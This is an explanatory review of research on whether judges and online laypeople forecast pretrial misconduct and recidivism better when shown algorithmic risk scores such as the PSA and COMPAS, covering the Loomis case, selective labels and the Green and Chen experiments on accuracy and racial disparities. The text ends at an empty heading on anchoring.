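# Do judges and laypeople predict better when shown algorithmic risk scores?

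## How risk scores reach judges, and what it means to predict better

In U.S. criminal courts, a risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again, based on facts such as age and criminal record. Courts give the score to a judge, who may follow it, weigh it against other things or ignore it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey that found at least one such algorithm in use in every state's criminal justice system. Whether people predict and decide better with these scores than without them is a separate question from whether the scores are accurate, and researchers began studying it rather late.

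Three decisions are at issue. The earliest is bail. Soon after an arrest, and often within minutes of seeing the person, a judge sets the conditions for leaving jail before trial. The judge can accept a promise to return, known as release on recognizance, or can demand money bail, a sum that the defendant must deposit first. The law asks for the lowest bail that will bring the person back to court and keep the public safe, so a forecast is most of the task. People who cannot pay stay in jail, and Albright cites an estimate that people awaiting trial make up two-thirds of jail inmates. (Money bail and detention are still different things. Some defendants pay and walk out, and some who owe nothing stay locked up because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.)

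Sentencing is less clear-cut because the judge must also punish, so the chance of a new offence is only one consideration. Parole, the early release of a prisoner by a board, is more like bail. Most of the research concerns bail, where there are many cases and the outcome to predict is narrowly defined.

### From a record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is an instrument for bail decisions whose developers publish every step of the calculation. It uses nine facts: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, missed court dates before that, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It does not use race or gender. The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and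 one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The developers derived the weights from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. Courts must report the three results separately, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit calculating them by hand.

Calculating the scores by hand is the best way to see what they contain. Suppose police arrest Daniel, an invented 21-year-old, for shoplifting while an earlier charge is still open. He has one misdemeanour conviction, missed one court date last year and has never served a sentence. The points come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the open charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, a total of 4, which converts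 to a score of 4. For a new arrest, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the open charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date, a total of 7, which converts to a score of 5. That score would be 4 if he were 23 with the same record. He has 2 points for violence, below the 4 needed for a violence flag, but he would be flagged if this arrest were for a violent offence.

A score of 5 doesn't specify an action, so before a court system can adopt the PSA, it has to write a local policy that matches each combination of scores to conditions of release. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, calls this policy a Release Conditions Matrix. The result is a recommendation, meaning an action that a rule attaches to a score. One county's matrix might recommend releasing Daniel with a monthly phone call, while another's might recommend money bail for the same scores.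 Albright describes this step as a normative mapping from predictions to actions, and uses Kentucky records to show that it can change decisions by itself. In practice, the scores and the recommendation arrive on one sheet, because software such as the *PSA Scoring App* computes the scores, looks them up in the matrix and prepares the report.

The judge then decides, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. New York City has its own scoring tool. A news report, *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, describes a 41-year-old contractor who scored 25 out of 25 for likelihood of appearing in court; the judge remarked on the perfect score and released him without bail. But judges often override the tool. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, by the Data Collaborative for Justice, covers thousands of cases and found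 that when the tool recommended release on recognizance between 2021 and 2023, judges agreed in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases.

COMPAS, a commercial product of the company Northpointe (now Equivant), works differently at almost every step. It dates from 1998, and courts and prison systems use it for sentencing and supervision as well as for bail. Its inputs come from the criminal file and an interview with the defendant, and the R Street Institute (2023) lists substance use, family, work, education and living situation among them. The formula is a trade secret. *Psychological AI* puts the number of variables above 130 and notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the formula is a simple weighted sum. The score ranks the defendant against a comparison group of offenders. A score of 4 means the fourth tenth of the group, with 60% of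 the group ranked riskier and 30% less risky. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 moderate and 8 to 10 high. An 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new crime, and it may not mean the same thing in two places, because each agency chooses its own comparison group. The formula can also be based on a small group. Northpointe developed the pretrial scale on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019).

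The best-known courtroom use of COMPAS led to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His presentence report showed high risk on all three COMPAS measures, but warned that the scores should not determine whether anyone goes to prison. The sentencing judge still cited the risk tools when he ruled out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a secret formula. The court allowed the use of COMPAS as long as the score does not determine the sentence, and it accepted the judge's explanation that he would have given the same sentence without it. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin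 said that, other things equal, a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely. He could be right about judges in general even if this judge described his own reasoning correctly. A single case cannot show what the judge would have done without the score, so researchers need many cases and a way to compare them.

### Three ways of deciding

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of making a decision. A person can decide without the score, a person can decide after seeing it, or someone can set a rule based only on the score, such as jailing everyone with a 5 or more, and apply it without exception.

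Suppose a judge alone gets 60 of 100 cases right, the score alone gets 70, and the judge with the score gets 65. Seeing the score helped the judge, but the score alone would have gotten five more cases right. If instead the judge alone gets 70 and the score alone gets 60, a judge who gets 65 with the score does better than the score but worse than without it. A study that makes only one of these comparisons can therefore report a success where the other would show a failure. Researchers use the term complementarity when the judge with the score does better than both the judge alone and the score alone, for example by getting 75 cases right in either scenario.

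The two tests also serve different people. A court deciding whether to buy an instrument needs to know whether judges with the score predict better than judges alone. Whether they also predict better than the score alone matters to someone asking what human discretion adds once the instrument is in place. Because the law keeps judges in charge, researchers can't observe decisions made by the score alone in a working court and have to simulate them.

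### Counting right and wrong

"Right" needs a definition. Imagine 100 defendants of whom 30 would miss court or face a new arrest if released, and 70 would not. A judge who treats one of the 70 as a risk has made a false positive. Treating one of the 30 as safe is a false negative. Here are three invented judges, and a rule that releases everybody:

| | Treated as risks | False positives | False negatives | Correct |
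|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 40 | 22 | 12 | 66 |
| Judge B | 55 | 31 | 6 | 63 |
| Judge C | 40 | 18 | 8 | 74 |
| Release everybody | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

Judge B is harsher than Judge A, with fewer false negatives and more false positives. B may rank defendants in the same order as A but detain at a lower level of risk, in which case they differ in leniency, not accuracy. Judge C detains as many people as A but chooses them more accurately. The table does not show disparity, a difference in outcomes between groups. If 16 of Judge A's 22 false positives were Black defendants and 6 were white, a change to 11 and 11 would leave every figure in the table the same. A risk score could plausibly change leniency, accuracy or disparity without changing the other two, and studies that report only a drop in arrests or a rise in releases don't show which one changed.

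The last row shows a problem with plain accuracy. Releasing everybody takes no skill, yet it beats Judge A because most people cause no trouble. One remedy is to weight the errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a false negative (a missed risk) a weight of 1 and let the weight of a false positive (a needless detention) vary. With equal weights, Judge A's errors add up to 34, against 30 for releasing everybody. If a needless detention counts half as much as a missed risk, Judge A's total falls to 23, while the total for releasing everybody stays at 30. How much a needless detention should count is a moral question that can't be settled with data.

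Another remedy is to grade how well the scores rank people, without using a cutoff. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person who got into trouble had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. Say two people who got into trouble had scores of 5 and 3, and three who did not had scores of 4, 2 and 1. Matching each person in the first group with each in the second makes six pairs. The scores order every pair correctly except the 3 and the 4, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Coin flips would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because only the order counts, someone who doubled every forecast would keep the same AUC, even if the forecasts were then far too high.

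Researchers often score percentage forecasts with the Brier measure, which is based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome. In the version where higher is better, a forecast of 30% for someone who stays out of trouble scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If the person does get into trouble, the same forecast scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, so a forecast of 90% for someone who stays out of trouble scores 0.19. It also rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% scores 0.79 on average, compared with 0.75 for a forecast of 10% and 0.70 for a forecast of zero.

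### The outcome nobody sees

All of these measures depend on knowing what each person would have done if released. Suppose the judge sets Daniel's bail at $2,000, and Daniel can't raise it and spends seven weeks in jail until his case ends. He misses no hearings because deputies bring him to them. Detaining him was a false positive if he would have come back on his own, and the judge was right if he wouldn't have, but nothing that happens later will show which is true. A rule that would have released Daniel is just as hard to grade, for the same reason. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the decisions under study determine whose outcomes get into the data.

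One repair is to assume that Daniel had the same 25% chance of getting into trouble as released defendants with his scores, which works only if the judge knew nothing more than the score contains. Judges have private information, meaning facts that they see and the score does not use. For example, Daniel may have mentioned in court that he was about to move to another state. If judges use such facts well, the people they detain are riskier than released people with identical scores, and the repair makes an algorithm that would free them look better than it is.

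The gap may affect judges as well as researchers. Judges can learn from the news or a later arrest report that they wrongly released a defendant, but no similar evidence shows them that they wrongly detained one. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Who decides?* suggests that this difference may push decision-makers towards harshness.

Researchers can partly get around the problem, and most of the ways to do so exploit some accident in how cases reach decision-makers. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposes a method called contraction. Suppose two judges receive similar defendants, and one releases 90 of every 100 while the other releases 80. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are all on record. The algorithm picks the 10 of them it rates riskiest, whom it would detain, and the remaining 80 are compared with the strict judge's 80. If 12 of the algorithm's group got into trouble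 and 16 of the strict judge's did, the algorithm chose better at the same release rate, and the comparison didn't require guessing what any detained person would have done. Parole allows a different approach, because prisoners who are denied it still get out eventually. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* checks its algorithm on people who were denied parole and later released when their sentences ended.

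The strongest design for studying what happens when a judge sees a score is to decide at random which cases come with one. Suppose judges without scores release 700 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 get into trouble and 500 do not. Judges with scores release 670 of another 1,000, of whom 180 get into trouble and 490 do not. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same unknown number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Judges with scores released 10 fewer of these people, so they made 10 more false positives (detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble). They also made 20 fewer false negatives (releasing someone who got into trouble). The scores therefore removed a net 10 errors per 1,000 cases, although the total number of errors in either group remains unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this subtraction needs no assumption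 about how judges reach their decisions, provided that the score affects defendants only through the judge. They can only put upper and lower limits on how the score alone compares with the judge, and those limits are sometimes far apart.

### The promise in the simulations

Much of the interest in this question goes back to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases and simulated letting it choose whom to jail. Crime by released defendants could fall by up to 24.7% with the same jailing rate, or the jailing rate could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A court could not achieve both reductions in full, because they are the ends of a range of possible policies. The simulated gains covered every category of crime, including violent crime, and could come with smaller racial disparities.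 The parole simulation produced a similar estimate, that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without more arrests.

Gains of that size suggest that judges misjudge risk, but they do not quite prove it. A judge may detain a low-risk defendant because she is severe about a certain kind of charge, or because of something said in the courtroom. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test that allows for both possibilities. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age group, those a judge releases from the riskiest tenth miss court 40% of the time, while those she detains from the safest tenth would have missed it at most 25% of the time. If she were predicting accurately and holding everyone in that group to one standard, the people she released could not be riskier on average than the people she detained, whatever private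 information she had. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make such systematic mistakes.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) shows that the 20% refers to five of the 25 busiest judges, who together heard 243,118 of the cases studied between November 2008 and November 2013. About half of the 25 fail the test before a correction for testing so many judges at once. After the correction, between 20% and 32% fail, depending on which traits the judges may legitimately care about. The share is at least 64% when the outcome is any pretrial misconduct rather than missed court dates alone. The judges who fail respond too little to differences in risk. Their clearest mistakes all involve the safest fifth and the riskiest fifth of defendants, mostly Black defendants, and the test detects none in the middle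 of the range.

The test's weak point is its list of traits that judges may care about. If a judge is lenient towards parents, and parenthood is not in the data but is correlated with missing court, the test can count that preference as an error. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this, and also caution that New York changed its bail law in 2019. When they simulate replacing the error-prone judges with a statistical rule, the rule does better for most of the values they try for the social cost of a needless detention, but for a middle range of values it does no better or does worse. In the published article, Rambachan retains a narrower finding, that algorithms improve on judges if they take over only the cases where the systematic mistakes occur.

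None of these judges had seen the algorithm's predictions. Both projects compared a person alone with a score alone, and Rambachan and Ludwig call replacing judges a thought exercise, since in practice the tools are there to assist them. To achieve the simulated 24.7% in practice, judges would have to change their minds in the right cases, mainly those of very safe and very risky defendants. Judges who give too little weight to the difference between a clean record and a long one may do the same with risk scores of 1 and 6.

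## The Green and Chen experiments: laypeople shown a score did worse than the score

Researchers can more easily test outside a courtroom whether people who see a score change their minds in the right cases. They can present the same defendants to people who see the score and people who don't, and can choose defendants whose outcomes are already known. Green and Chen (2019) ran such an experiment with online workers in June 2018 and reported it in *Disparate Interactions*. It compares all three ways of deciding: person alone, person with score, and score alone.

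### Building the score and the task

Green and Chen began with U.S. Department of Justice records on 151,461 people arrested for felonies between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large counties. They kept the 47,141 Black and white adults who were released before trial and had complete records. Of these, 20.3% missed court, 15.0% were arrested again, and 29.8% had at least one of these outcomes. Keeping only released defendants avoids the problem of selective labels, but the results don't cover the people whom judges detained, whose outcomes may be harder to predict.

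Green and Chen trained a model on four-fifths of these records. It uses five facts about a defendant: age, type of offence, number of prior arrests, number of prior convictions, and whether the person had missed court before. It does not use race or gender. Its AUC was 0.67, about the same as that of COMPAS or the PSA. Its forecasts, rounded to the nearest 10%, ran from 10% to 60%. They were well calibrated for both Black and white defendants, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the people with a forecast of 30% did get into trouble.

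Green and Chen drew the experiment's 500 profiles from the other fifth of the records. To protect privacy, they used only defendants whose details matched those of at least two other people in the data. This excluded unusual cases, where human judgment might have added the most.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After Green and Chen dropped those who failed checks of attention or comprehension, 554 remained. Each read short descriptions of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each one was to miss court or be arrested again. The descriptions gave the five facts the model used, plus race and gender, because judges see those too. Green and Chen also showed the model's forecast to 304 participants, chosen at random, but not to the other 250. The participants made 7,600 forecasts with the score and 6,250 without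 it.

Participants earned $2 for taking part and up to 8 cents more per forecast, in proportion to the Brier measure, so honest estimates paid best. Before starting, they had to pass a short test on the instructions, including this point.

### Better than alone, worse than the score

| | Average Brier reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Person with score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
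| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The false positive rates use a 50% cutoff. All the differences in the table are statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

If participants had copied the score, their average would have risen from 0.756 to 0.807, a gain of 0.051. It actually rose to 0.786, a gain of 0.030, or about 59% of the possible gain. For false positives, they achieved 2.9 points of a possible 7.6-point improvement, or 38%.

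Participants could have matched the score's performance by copying it, but 195 of the 304 who saw it did worse than it over their 25 cases. Another 37 tied with it, and 72 (23.7%) did better. Some of the 72 were probably lucky, because 25 outcomes is a small sample. In an exit survey, 156 people described how they had used the score. The ten who said they always followed it averaged 0.81, and the nine who ignored it averaged 0.77. Most people either started from the score and adjusted it or made up their own minds first and then took it into account, and both groups averaged 0.79.

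A participant who answered 30% for every defendant, without reading anything, would have earned about 0.791 on average (0.298 × 0.51 + 0.702 × 0.91), since 29.8% of the 500 got into trouble. That is slightly more than participants earned when shown the score. It is only 0.016 less than the score's predictions would have earned on their own, so the score was a modest improvement on knowing how common trouble was.

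Participants who didn't see the score did poorly because their forecasts were too spread out. When they rated defendants above the score, their forecasts averaged 25 percentage points too high compared with it, and when they rated defendants below it, 11 points too low. Squared error gives large misses extra weight. Some of the improvement among people shown the score may therefore have come from moving their forecasts towards the middle, without getting any better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. An AUC for the participants would have settled this, but Green and Chen don't give one. The drop in false positives doesn't settle it, because it could have come from people making fewer forecasts above 50%.

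### How much weight people gave the score

To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen compared the two groups' average forecasts for the same defendant:

influence = (average with score − average without score) ÷ (score − average without score)

Suppose participants who don't see the score give a defendant 50% on average, the score is 30%, and participants who see it average 38%. The influence is (38 − 50) ÷ (30 − 50), or 0.6, because the forecasts moved six-tenths of the way to the score. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. The formula can give values far outside this range when the score and the unaided average are nearly equal. With an unaided average of 31%, a score of 30% and an aided average of 33%, it gives −2. Green and Chen therefore left out 112 defendants for whom the gap was under 5 points. For the rest, the influence averaged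 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment.

An average like this can't show whether people followed the score in the right cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the loss from following a score too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. If two people each side with the score in half of their disagreements with it, but one does so when the score is more accurate and the other when her own guess is, the second person's predictions will be much worse. Participants in Green and Chen's task had little basis for choosing when to follow the score, since race and gender were the only things they knew that the model did not use. The sensible policy was to follow the score nearly every time.

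Participants had little sense of how well they or the score had done. At the end, they rated their confidence in their own forecasts from 1 to 5, and the more confident ones had done worse. Their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on the 25 defendants they saw, although its average reward on those sets ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. They could not judge its fairness either, though they knew roughly how much they had relied on it. Their failure to judge accuracy counts less against them because nobody told them what became of the defendants.

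### Disparate interactions

Green and Chen use the term "disparate interactions" for responses to a score that lead people to forecast higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Even a score that is equally well calibrated for both groups can have this effect when people interpret it.

When the score was lower than the unaided average, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, a significant difference (p = 0.02). If the unaided average were 30% and the score were 40%, the final forecast would be about 36.8% for a Black defendant and 35.4% for a white one.

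Seeing a higher score raised forecasts by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.076). It becomes significant (7.7 against 6.4 points, p = 0.003) if every forecast is treated as a separate observation. That test probably overstates the evidence, because each person made 25 forecasts and many people rated the same defendant.

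It is also unclear which group the participants treated wrongly. The score was more accurate than they were, so moving further towards it probably improved their forecasts about Black defendants. The unfairness is that when the score was higher than their own estimate, they raised their forecasts less for white defendants.

Racial differences are clearer when forecasts are compared with the score itself. Participants went above the score in 30.0% of forecasts about Black defendants and 22.0% of those about white defendants. They went below it in 29.2% of forecasts about Black defendants and 37.2% of those about white defendants, and matched it in 40.8% for both groups. On average, their forecasts were 2.4 points above the score for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants, a highly significant difference.

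Much of this seems to come from counting the same facts twice. Say a man's five prior convictions have already raised his score from 30% to 40%. A participant who sees the 40%, notices the convictions and answers 50% has counted them twice. Participants tended to go above the score for people who were young, had long records, had missed court before or faced a violent charge, all of which the model had already used. Black defendants in the sample had 2.3 prior convictions on average and white defendants 1.5, so double-counting raised forecasts for Black defendants more often even if nobody was thinking about race. With these facts held constant, race had no significant link to the departures from the score. On the influence measure, however, both race and prior convictions predicted how far people moved towards the score when it was higher than forecasts made without it, so double-counting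 explains only part of the racial gap in influence.

Participants who saw the score achieved almost the same share of the possible gain in accuracy for Black defendants (58.7%) as for white defendants (59.7%). But their false positive rate was 18.3% for Black defendants, about twice the 9.0% rate for white defendants. The rate was also higher for Black defendants when people forecast without the score and when the score was used alone.

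### Changing how people see the score

Laypeople may have done worse than the score because it was presented poorly. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (March 2019), Green and Chen tested this explanation with six conditions and two tasks. In one task, 1,156 participants predicted pretrial misconduct. In the other, 732 predicted whether borrowers would default on Lending Club loans. Each participant judged 40 cases drawn from a set of 300.

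One group made predictions without a score, and a second saw the score as a plain number. A third started with the prediction set to the score and could change it. A fourth made a prediction, then saw the score and could revise. A fifth saw the score along with the facts that had raised or lowered it, and a sixth learned the true outcome after each prediction.

Green and Chen set three standards. For accuracy, people should forecast better with the score than without it. For reliability, they should be able to judge how accurate they and the score are, and should rely on the score more when it is more accurate. For fairness, they should respond to the score the same way whatever the race or gender of the person being scored.

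| | Pretrial average | Share of possible gain | Loan average | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0% | 0.757 | 0% |
| Score as a plain number | 0.774 | 46% | 0.802 | 68% |
| Own forecast first, then score | 0.782 | 60% | 0.813 | 82% |
| Score, then true outcome | 0.751 | 1% | 0.779 | 33% |
| Score alone | 0.803 | 100% | 0.823 | 100% |

Participants largely met the accuracy standard. They predicted better with the score than without it, however it was shown, except in the pretrial task when they also learned the outcomes. Filling in the answer in advance or explaining the score did not significantly change performance compared with showing the plain number. In the pretrial task, people did worse than the score alone however it was shown. Answering 30% every time would have earned about 0.781 in that task, as much as people earned in the best condition. In the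 loan task it would have earned about 0.806, and people who made their own forecast before seeing the score earned more than that.

Forecasting before seeing the score seems to have helped in two ways. Participants who did this averaged 0.772 on their initial forecasts, against 0.750 for people who never saw a score, apparently because they had learned from earlier scores what a reasonable forecast looks like. Seeing each defendant's score then raised their average to 0.782.

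Learning the outcomes made participants' forecasts worse, apparently because many began to forecast after the first case as if their answers should be yes or no, like the outcomes. In the pretrial task, answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common after the first case. The share of forecasts that matched the score fell from 42.9% on the first case to an average of 26.4% on the other 39. The Brier measure heavily penalizes extreme answers such as 0% when they are wrong.

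No condition met the reliability standard. Confidence was never associated with better forecasts, and in two of the loan conditions it was associated with worse ones. Participants in every condition failed to judge the score's accuracy, even when they saw every outcome, so the same failure in the earlier experiment is harder to attribute to not seeing outcomes. People relied more on the score in cases where it did better in only one of ten combinations of task and condition, which was loans with an explanation. In three of the pretrial conditions, they relied on it less in those cases. Green and Chen think this is a problem for the *Loomis* decision, which depends on courts using discretion when they weigh a defendant's COMPAS score. The evidence may be too limited to support that conclusion, since the participants had so little information that the score lacked and that could have helped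 them spot its mistakes.

The fairness results cover only the pretrial task, because the loan records did not include race. When the score was higher than people's unaided forecasts, it had more influence for Black defendants in all five conditions that showed it, and the gap was significant in three. When the score was shown as a plain number, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. When the score was lower than the unaided forecasts, it had more influence for white defendants, but the gap was significant only among people who made a forecast before seeing the score. In every condition, participants' forecasts were on average above the score for Black defendants and below it for white defendants. This pattern was significant in all conditions except the one where people forecast first, where it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

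The gaps were smallest when participants made their own forecast before seeing the score. Part of the reduction in the influence gap could come from how it was measured, since Green and Chen compared these participants with their own first answers and everyone else with the average of the group that had no score. But the gap in departures from the score doesn't depend on that comparison, and it was also smaller, at 0.6 points against 2.3 for participants who were simply shown the score.

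### A repeat with the same defendants

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) used the same 300 defendants with 1,096 new participants, who made 50 forecasts each. Average performance was 0.719 for people without the score, 0.770 for people who forecast first and then saw it, and about 0.80 for the score alone. As in the earlier experiments, people shown the score did better than people without it but worse than the score alone.

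Only some of the findings about race held up. When the score was higher than a participant's first answer, it again had more influence on predictions for Black defendants (0.35) than for white defendants (0.27). But participants no longer departed from the score in opposite directions by race. Their predictions were slightly above it for both groups, and a little further above it for white defendants. The evidence that the score's influence differs by race is therefore stronger than the evidence that departures from the score do.

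Noti and Chen also reanalyzed the 2019 data on people who made a forecast before seeing the score. In 36% of cases the person's first answer was closer to the outcome than the score was, and in 32% of those cases seeing the score made the final forecast worse. These figures may overstate how much human insight was wasted, because it is easy to be closer to a yes-or-no outcome. Someone who always answers 0% will be closer than any score whenever the defendant stays out of trouble, which was about two-thirds of the time, but will average only about 0.68 on the Brier measure.

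Participants' predictions could still be improved somewhat. Noti and Chen trained a second model to show the score only when it was likely to help. Participants then averaged 0.781 on a measure based on squared errors, compared with 0.801 for the score alone. On a measure based on absolute errors, they did slightly better than the score.

### Online workers and judges

The main limit of these results is that the participants were online workers, not judges. Judges have more practice at this kind of forecast, usually have more information about the instrument, and see far more of each case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in court, note that seeing more of the case can help or hurt, because a judge may learn something relevant that the score leaves out or may be swayed by a defendant's manner. Laboratory profiles include neither those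 extra facts nor the defendant's manner. Participants also only made forecasts, whereas judges must decide what to do. Green and Chen (2020) studied such decisions separately in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

Green and Chen argue that experiments like theirs can identify problems worth looking for in real courts. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020), a short summary of both experiments, calls such work "no substitute for in situ evaluations". Green and Chen also give reasons to expect some of the results to carry over to judges, citing research in which judges fall for many of the same cognitive illusions as other people and respond to scores differently depending on the defendant's race. Lurie and Mulligan (2020), in *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges*, doubt that online workers can stand in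 for judges at all.

Green and Chen suggest that the racial gaps might be wider in a courtroom, where the judge sees the defendant's face and not just the word "black" or "white" in a profile. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), an experiment with laypeople, gives some reason to doubt this, because participants who saw race labels and photographs were less likely to predict a new offence for Black defendants than for white ones.

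The weight that laypeople gave the score may be the result least likely to hold for judges. Green and Chen cite research in which people with more expertise took less advice, and a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges believed that a statistical instrument could predict risk better than they could. Judges who don't believe this would probably move much less than 61% of the way towards a score.

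## Other experiments with laypeople: anchoring, feedback and the design of the task

Without the score, Green and Chen's participants made less accurate predictions than the score alone. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College, however, had found in 2018 that laypeople who saw no score were about as accurate as COMPAS. If laypeople are usually that accurate, showing them a score is unlikely to help much.

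### When laypeople match COMPAS

Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each 50 short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description covered the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and past adult and juvenile offences. Participants answered yes or no to whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), a prediction based only on age and number of prior convictions can also match COMPAS.

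Dressel and Farid's experiment tested only one task, which was in some ways easy. Participants saw only a few facts, all of them useful, and learned after every answer whether they had been right. And 48% of the defendants had a new arrest, so someone who predicted one about half the time was not overestimating the risk. Dressel and Farid nevertheless believed that their results cast doubt on statistical prediction tools in general, as Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues noted in a reply. (Four of its eight authors worked for the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.)

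Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, varied all three conditions with 645 new participants, who made 50 forecasts each. They asked for a probability, on a scale that left out 50% so that every answer also counted as a yes or a no. These are the shares of correct answers for the Florida defendants:

| Outcome to predict | How common it was | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS |
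|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| New violent arrest | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% |

When predicting any new arrest, people were almost as accurate as COMPAS even without feedback, much as Dressel and Farid had found. For violent arrests, COMPAS was 89% accurate, no better than predicting "no" for everybody. People without feedback were far less accurate because they predicted "yes" much too often. They were wrong in 40 cases out of 100, and only 11 of those 100 defendants had a new violent arrest, so at least 29 of the errors were false positives. Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told all the participants how rare violent arrests were, but only those who saw the outcome after each case became less inclined to predict one.

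So far the difference is mainly in harshness, not in ranking. To test ranking with more facts, Lin and colleagues used records from two other states, scored with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which covers factors such as employment, friends and substance use. Some participants saw only age, sex and the number of past arrests, while others saw longer descriptions built from ten LSI-R risk factors. With the short descriptions, people ranked the cases about as well as a statistical model given the same facts. With the long ones, the model's ranking improved but people's rankings hardly changed. In the set where 9% returned to custody, the half that people rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% for a random half. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by LSI-R score and 80% when ranked by the model.

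Dressel and Farid's result therefore seems correct for a narrow kind of task. It does not conflict with Green and Chen's result, because fewer than a third of the defendants in that study got into trouble and most of the participants got no feedback. Judges also rarely get feedback, and they see more than five facts.

### Small changes in accuracy

Vaccaro and Waldo (2019) drew 40 defendants from the same Florida records and recruited 225 online workers. One group saw only the descriptions, and a second also saw each defendant's COMPAS score. A third saw the score and a warning, based on the *Loomis* decision, that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. Accuracy was 54.2% without the score, 51.0% with it, and 53.5% with the score and the warning. Neither the score nor the warning made a statistically significant difference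 to accuracy. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time.

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found a small improvement. Their 103 participants came from Prolific, another website for paid online tasks, and said they had served on a jury. Each judged 50 of the defendants from Dressel and Farid's experiment. They first answered yes or no, then saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction and answered again. The instructions stated that the program was right 68% of the time. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 answers, 340 of them to match the program.

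Two-thirds of the changes went from yes to no. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people follow advice more readily when it favours the defendant, but their counts of disagreements suggest that participants had many more occasions to change in that direction. Participants at first predicted a new crime in 48% of cases and the program in 32%, so in most disagreements only the participant predicted a crime. Seeing the program's prediction reduced those disagreements by 18%, from 1,149 to 939. Disagreements in which only the program predicted a crime fell by 26%, from 309 to 229, so participants were no more willing to follow a prediction that favoured the defendant. Overall, participants became slightly more lenient, with yes answers falling from 48% to 46%.

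In follow-up studies with about 20 people per condition, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to make participants use the advice more. Paying them for agreeing with the program worked, but paying them for correct answers did not. Accuracy reached 64.5% when participants were paid for agreeing and also lost 50 pence each time they went against the program and were wrong. The groups were too small for the exact figure to mean much, but it makes sense that more agreement would help, since the participants had no facts that the program lacked.

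### Anchoring or taking advice

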